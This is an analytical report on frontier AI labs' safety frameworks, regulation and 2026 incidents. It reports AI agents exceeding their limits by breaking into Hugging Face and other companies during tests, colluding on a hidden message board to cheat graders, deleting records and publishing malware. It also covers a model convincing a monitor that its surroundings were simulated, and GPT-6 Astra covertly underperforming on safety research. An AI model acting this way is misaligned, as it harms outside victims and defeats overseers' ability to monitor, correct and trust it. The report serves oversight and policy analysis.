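| Dangers with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Main evidence | Arguments and test results in regular risk reports | Automated tests, then deeper studies | "Early warning" tests with alert levels |
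| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | Internal governance bodies |
| If a rival is less careful | No promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | May lower safeguards, within limits | May judge that its own release adds little risk |

The labs disagree about which dangers need a threshold. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it held back Mythos Preview because of that risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google has a threshold for manipulation.

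Google's alert levels are meant to warn it before a model reaches a threshold, so that it has time to prepare. But Google can change an alert level if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the threshold. That makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the people who should respond to an alert change the level that triggers it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but finds its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

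### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the organisation SaferAI, scores twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Low scores are unsurprising when a new industry has to meet the standards of much older ones, but most of the companies could do much better by copying their peers. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the best existing practices and the median company was widest in governance, where the best practices would have earned 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

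The wording was also vague. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that promises to pause if risk becomes "unacceptable" can decide afterwards what that means. If it instead promised to pause when a model passes a named test, the public could see it break the promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell later whether it kept its word.

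METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve policies. The policies of Amazon, Cohere, xAI and the Korean company Naver had no such conditions. None of the twelve policies came from a Chinese developer.

These comparisons cover companies' written policies, not whether the companies follow them. They also predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies.

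### Promises kept and promises rewritten

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In the same update it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before that level was needed.

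Anthropic has also kept promises. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage by more capable models, and it did so for Opus 4.6. It also published its second company-wide risk report within its own six-month deadline.

OpenAI once said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", but it later rewrote that rule, Fortune (2025) reported. It can now release a High-capability model once it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Experts were divided over the change, and some praised the clearer risk categories.

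OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical capability. It had not yet done so when it announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

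It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It paused many tasks involving Astra but acknowledged that some training and testing continued under new security rules. OpenAI kept the promise if those rules met the Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard, the kind of gap Stelling and colleagues describe.

Promises like these also depend on having staff to carry them out. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

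### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy is the most disputed. According to GovAI, the company had committed from 2023 to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable, regardless of what rivals did.

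Version 3.0 replaced this on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development or release in only two situations.

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
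- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not meet this definition, so neither promise applied to it.

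Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful lab stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk from rivals' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

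Critics can answer that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and the new policy leaves Anthropic free not to pause in that situation. Anthropic also gave up the old promise before it had been tested, since it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". GovAI sees value in honesty about what one company can promise, but worries that competitors will weaken their own policies in response.

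The honesty argument has some merit, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort. But the old wording gave staff and outsiders a definite commitment to hold Anthropic to, while the new wording depends on Anthropic's judgement of its rivals.

Other labs also make allowances for competition. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it can consider that similar models with few protections are already available, and its clause has no conditions like OpenAI's. If every lab reasons this way, each relaxation can justify the next, and Stelling and colleagues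 warn that standards could fall across the industry.

### A game between two labs

The competition argument is easier to judge as a simple game in which two equally strong labs each choose whether to wait for better safeguards or to race. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the lab.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
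| Lab A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both labs like it best when both wait. But a lab that waits alone gets nothing, so if each expects the other to race, both will. Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Waiting is better for lab A only if *p*, the chance that its rivals wait, is above 2/3. A lab may therefore race even if it wants everyone to slow down. More competitors make this more likely. If A has four rivals, each 90% likely to wait, and a single racer is enough to spoil the result, the chance that all four wait is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the 2/3 needed.

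A lab would have more reason to wait if inspectors could confirm that rivals had stopped, because that would raise *p*. A legal penalty that took 1 point from any lab that raced would lower the required *p* from 2/3 to 1/3. Waiting alone would also be worth more if, for instance, customers preferred the careful lab. If it were worth 1 instead of 0, the required *p* would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

Trust between labs is no longer enough if the winner of a race takes most of the market. If racing while the other lab waits were worth 5, each lab would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do, and only outside enforcement could keep both waiting.

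Which version of the game is closer to reality depends partly on how long a lab waits. OpenAI briefly slowed Astra, although Anthropic did not do the same, and still released a model it considered ahead of Anthropic's best. A lab can evidently pause for a short time without losing much, but nobody knows whether the same is true of a year. The game also leaves out the public, who would suffer much of the harm if a race went badly.

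### Calls to slow down together

Labs that want to wait but can't trust each other have a reason to ask for common rules. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In the game, such tools would raise *p*.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require leading labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

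David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, usually by putting competitors at a disadvantage. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large lab can afford evaluators and compliance lawyers more easily than a new one. But Anthropic's policy counts against Sacks's explanation, because it recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. So does the waiting period, which would slow whichever lab had the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. Whether the law favoured incumbents would depend on its details, especially which companies it covered.

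Others think the plan does far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think developers can't reliably choose the goals of a much smarter AI, and that a mistake would leave nobody alive to correct it. If they are right, waiting 90 days helps only when a lab can establish in that time that its model is safe, and current tools don't allow that.

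Amodei opposes a general pause. The main practical difficulty is enforcement, since a pause would have to cover every country able to train such models. The longer it lasted, the more a secret violator could gain. But the less reliable current safety tests are, the stronger the case for a pause, because a shorter delay followed by an unreliable test achieves little.

### What the law requires

Governments have so far mostly required labs to write safety frameworks and follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers both internal use and release of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and publish their reasons for any material change to the framework.

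A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. Companies can also rewrite a commitment, as Anthropic did, which is not the same as breaking it.

Labs have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California act and the EU's rules, and Anthropic also handles legal requirements separately from its main policy. OpenAI's new document covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risks it had removed from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Legal requirements may therefore have led the company to publicly address more risks.

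The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice (not the one on marking AI content) that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as The Next Web explained that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

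The Commission may soon use these powers in a major case for the first time. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both companies disclosed the break-ins during tests. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. California does not appear to have fined any lab under its act so far.

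Some lawyers argue that the EU has no authority over these incidents, The Next Web reported in October. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption applies more clearly to an unreleased model, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, than to a model already on sale. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could dispute whether a test that reached real systems only by accident counts as such testing. If the exemption applies, EU law would leave a gap before release, when a lab knows least about its model.

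### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Regulators and boards can act on a broken promise only if they know about it, and employees are usually the first to find out. OpenAI invites any employee to report possible violations of its framework and says it will investigate them. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect the people who make them, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

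On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

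Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has to protect some secrets, including ones that would help attackers, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether METR was entitled to it, and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety.

California's act protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not protect employees who report the danger to METR, even though labs rely on METR to check their claims.

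On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would carry out assessments from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Clear rules like these could protect the company's secrets and the staff who talk to evaluators. They will be more convincing once an employee has relied on them to give an evaluator unwelcome information without losing their job.

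## Whether the measures keep pace with the models

Evaluators working inside a lab could check whether its newer models behave better than its older ones, but for now most of the figures come from the labs themselves.

### Failure rates from one model to the next

For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared five models on computer tasks that it had chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Every model ran in the same basic software, without the extra protections that OpenAI's customers normally get.

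| Model | Released in 2026 | Unwanted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 9.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 2.4% |

Anthropic's rate roughly halved between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's fell to about a ninth of its earlier level between Sol and Astra. But the test is internal to OpenAI, so Anthropic can't easily check the scores. OpenAI gives no figure for Google's Gemini and leaves out Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

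In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports a fall from 18.8% to 3.4% instead of the fall from 22.0% to 2.4%, apparently from a similar test run in different software. Customers would see a smaller change than either pair of figures suggests, because the protections already stopped many of Sol's mistakes. With OpenAI's default instructions on when to ask the user first, the rate fell from 8.0% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra. With a second model reviewing risky actions, it fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. A ninefold improvement in the model without protections is therefore closer to a two- or threefold improvement in the product. The instructions also made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data (4.5% with them, 4.3% without).

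Newer models are also worse than their predecessors in some respects. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The scores of OpenAI's models for handling cybersecurity requests safely in ordinary chats fell from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.970 for Astra and 0.957 for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 shows a larger drop in conversations of several turns about biological weapons. Through the developer interface, the share of safe responses fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1, while on Claude's website it fell only from 92% to 89%.

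OpenAI's Dots agents also overstepped their limits more often on longer assignments. OpenAI tested them on chains of related tasks in which the limits changed along the way. The agent moderately overstepped its limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. It committed no severe violations in either case, but these agents are meant to work for much longer than a single chat.

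### More work, more failures

A falling failure rate doesn't guarantee fewer failures. Suppose a lab's agents carry out a million tasks in a year and go seriously wrong in 0.1% of them, or 1,000 tasks. The next year the rate halves to 0.05%, but people give the agents 4.6 million tasks, so the number of failures rises to 2,300.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*, 2026). Use may not have grown as fast, and Epoch expects the growth in capacity to slow. But if use did grow 4.6-fold a year, the failure rate would have to fall by 78% a year to keep the number of failures constant.

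Some of OpenAI's recent progress was faster than that. In its simulation of internal coding work, Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, which came out eight weeks earlier. At Epoch's rate, use grows by about 26% in eight weeks, so the number of serious failures would still have dropped by about 40%. Failures would soon become rare if every new model improved this much, but GPT-5.6 overstepped more than the model before it, and so did GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled.

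A single failure can also do more damage than before. OpenAI tested whether models could write working attacks for software flaws disclosed in the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time according to the launch announcement, or 31.5% according to a later addition to the system card. Its success rate was about six or seven times Sol's, while the rate of serious flags had only halved.

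### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got onto the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

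Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for METR and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They were mostly stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had solved. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left. Others kept going for days after they had found the answer they needed, because they believed that the grader also checked how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not.

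OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the security team repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its own models were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day it connected them to the intrusion.

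OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Its capability tests had also been reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, reports that the models couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. Two days later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A different model did most of the work, and Hugging Face might not have counted as well defended by the tests' standards. Still, testing one agent at a time can't show what hundreds can do together.

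In the search that followed OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. It found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Its later assessment of the incidents describes these outcomes:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
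- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to end its task.

All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection on. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. After finding it, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and also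 gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

The UK AI Security Institute found a further case in its own testing. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to get malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Anthropic's partner had left internet access on by mistake, but the institute had provided it deliberately, as Anthropic points out. Better isolation would therefore not fully solve the problem, because many useful agents need the internet. A second outside tester reported more cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking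 during testing* (2026).

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta blamed an outside testing company's configuration mistake. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's models had broken into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). Both developers confirmed the events, but neither appears to have published an investigation as detailed as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so outsiders can't easily tell what Meta's and Google's tests missed.

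OpenAI and Anthropic had both run the models with fewer safeguards than customers get, to measure what the models could do, so the break-ins are weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that the instructions and software in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test. But labs regularly run their strongest models without those protections, and in these cases the two companies didn't have adequate replacements.

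### What the labs can show

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic responded to the incidents by raising its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The old rating was probably too confident, because Claude models had already broken into real systems without Anthropic noticing. The company kept the new rating for Mythos 5.1, which seems to be better behaved than Mythos 5. In a simulation of the malicious-software case, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Because the ratings are words rather than probabilities, readers can't tell how much more likely Anthropic now thinks a catastrophe is.

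The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the figure implies for real systems.

Even a complete record of an incident may not show why it happened. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. Weeks later it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers had rerun the model from various points in the transcript, editing what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue. The company says it shouldn't have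 made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the old transcripts, the monitor caught the other incidents but missed the worst one, because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that nothing was real. A separate monitor that can block actions as they happen did catch this behaviour reliably.

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company promises not to let monitorability fall below some limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card doesn't state the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra already is to it.

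Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world has important gaps, partly because developers build and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test the safeguards under realistic conditions.

### Release dates, testing time and money

Major releases have come closer together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 eleven weeks later and Opus 4.5 sixteen weeks after that. In 2026, Opus 5 came about six weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 less than six weeks after Opus 5. OpenAI took sixteen weeks to go from o3 to GPT-5 in 2025, but only eight from GPT-5.6 to Astra. These comparisons depend on which releases count as major, since GPT-5.2 appeared four weeks after GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A shorter interval also doesn't prove that a lab tested less, because labs can work on several models at once.

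No leading lab appears to publish how long it spends on safety testing in total, though some outside testers report how long they had. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, about a third of the time between that model and Opus 5. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete its tests of how well monitoring works on Astra when it acts as an agent, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

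Learning from failures takes even longer. The break-in of January 2026 was not discovered until August. By then Anthropic had released at least Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Opus 5, so it could not apply any lessons from the incident to training and testing those models before their release.

Information on spending is even scarcer. The labs don't appear to publish complete safety budgets or counts of safety staff. The best figure is from OpenAI, which says its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. This excludes safety training and research, so it doesn't measure the company's total effort. But it does show how careful monitoring can put a lab at a competitive disadvantage, since a rival that skipped it could do the same work with about 17% less computing power.

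OpenAI also disclosed that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, equivalent to running one chip for nearly 23 years. That is a serious effort, but OpenAI doesn't say how much computing it used to make Astra more capable.

### Using AI for safety research

Labs hope to make up for the shortage of time and people by having models do the safety work. OpenAI expects AI to carry out most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that protections improve as capabilities do. The idea is sensible, and labs already rely on it. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, too many for any human team, by using software to pick out 9.2 million and having Claude review those.

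Research is harder to delegate to a model than searching. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research and about 16% when told it was capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

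If the same gap held across all research, a lab that split Astra's time equally would get 10 units of safety work for every 16 of capabilities work. AI would speed up both, but safety would fall further behind. OpenAI tested only certain tasks, so the gap across all research could be much smaller.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts Astra had, which makes it awkward to fix. Safety researchers sometimes need a model to do things that sound harmful, such as teaching another model to evade monitors so that the researchers can build better monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A refusal would also have done less damage to the research, because researchers can give the work to someone else if a model refuses, but if it quietly does a bad job, they may conclude that a good idea has failed.

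OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, as did a pre-release test in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra never sabotaged safety research in a simulated AI company and very rarely refused to help. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI couldn't identify the exact cause. Sol's results offer some hope that a model can be very capable without behaving this way.

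### The optimistic case

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehave less than their predecessors on most of the tests described here. OpenAI created some of its tests only after Astra had finished training. Labs can also correct specific faults quickly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test for the same kind of overreach, and Astra never overreached on it. Anthropic found that more alignment training made its models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence, the fault behind its worst incident.

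Defences against outsiders have improved as well. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. By September 2026, Gray Swan's prompt injection attacks succeeded only 8.5% of the time against Astra and 1.0% against Fable 5.1, even with 15 attempts. The attacks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is probably too large for that difference alone to explain.

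The summer's incidents can also support optimism. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals of their own, worked together or tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's agents did work together, but they were trying to pass a test. The labs then isolated their systems better, extended their monitoring and, in OpenAI's case, paused some training. If AI failures continue to be limited accidents that developers can study, studying each one should make the next less likely.

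### The pessimistic case

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*Forbes Australia*, *'Sock puppets'*). The concern is that models are learning to game the grading used in training.

If so, better test results offer little reassurance, because such a model would look safer and safer until it could gain more by disregarding its graders. In one disturbing example, some of the Hugging Face agents attacked another company for days to satisfy a grader they had misunderstood. A takeover needs to succeed only once, so labs can learn from accidents only while the accidents stay small.

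Outside assessments of the companies also support pessimists. In SaferAI's 2025 study of twelve safety frameworks, no company scored above 35%, and the average in that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100. Those scores suggest that the companies are poorly prepared for a dangerous model, though they don't show that any model is dangerous. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", and called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems.

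### Evidence that could separate the two

Both sides can explain falling failure rates in tests, and the incidents don't show which is right either. Anthropic's models seem to have been trying to finish their tasks, which fits both the optimists' picture of overeager assistants and Christiano's picture of systems that pursue the score and little else.

Figures from real work would be more useful. A lab could count the serious incidents it finds in actual use, using the same criteria for every model, and divide by the number of tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor enough of their own staff's use to begin doing this. The optimists would predict that the rate falls by more than 78% a year for as long as use grows as fast as Epoch's estimate, and that models do equally well on work nobody seems to be grading. If Christiano is right, behaviour will improve mainly where graders can see it. To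 compare these predictions, an outside group such as METR would have to choose some of the work and check it by other means, because a lab's own monitors might miss the failures that matter.
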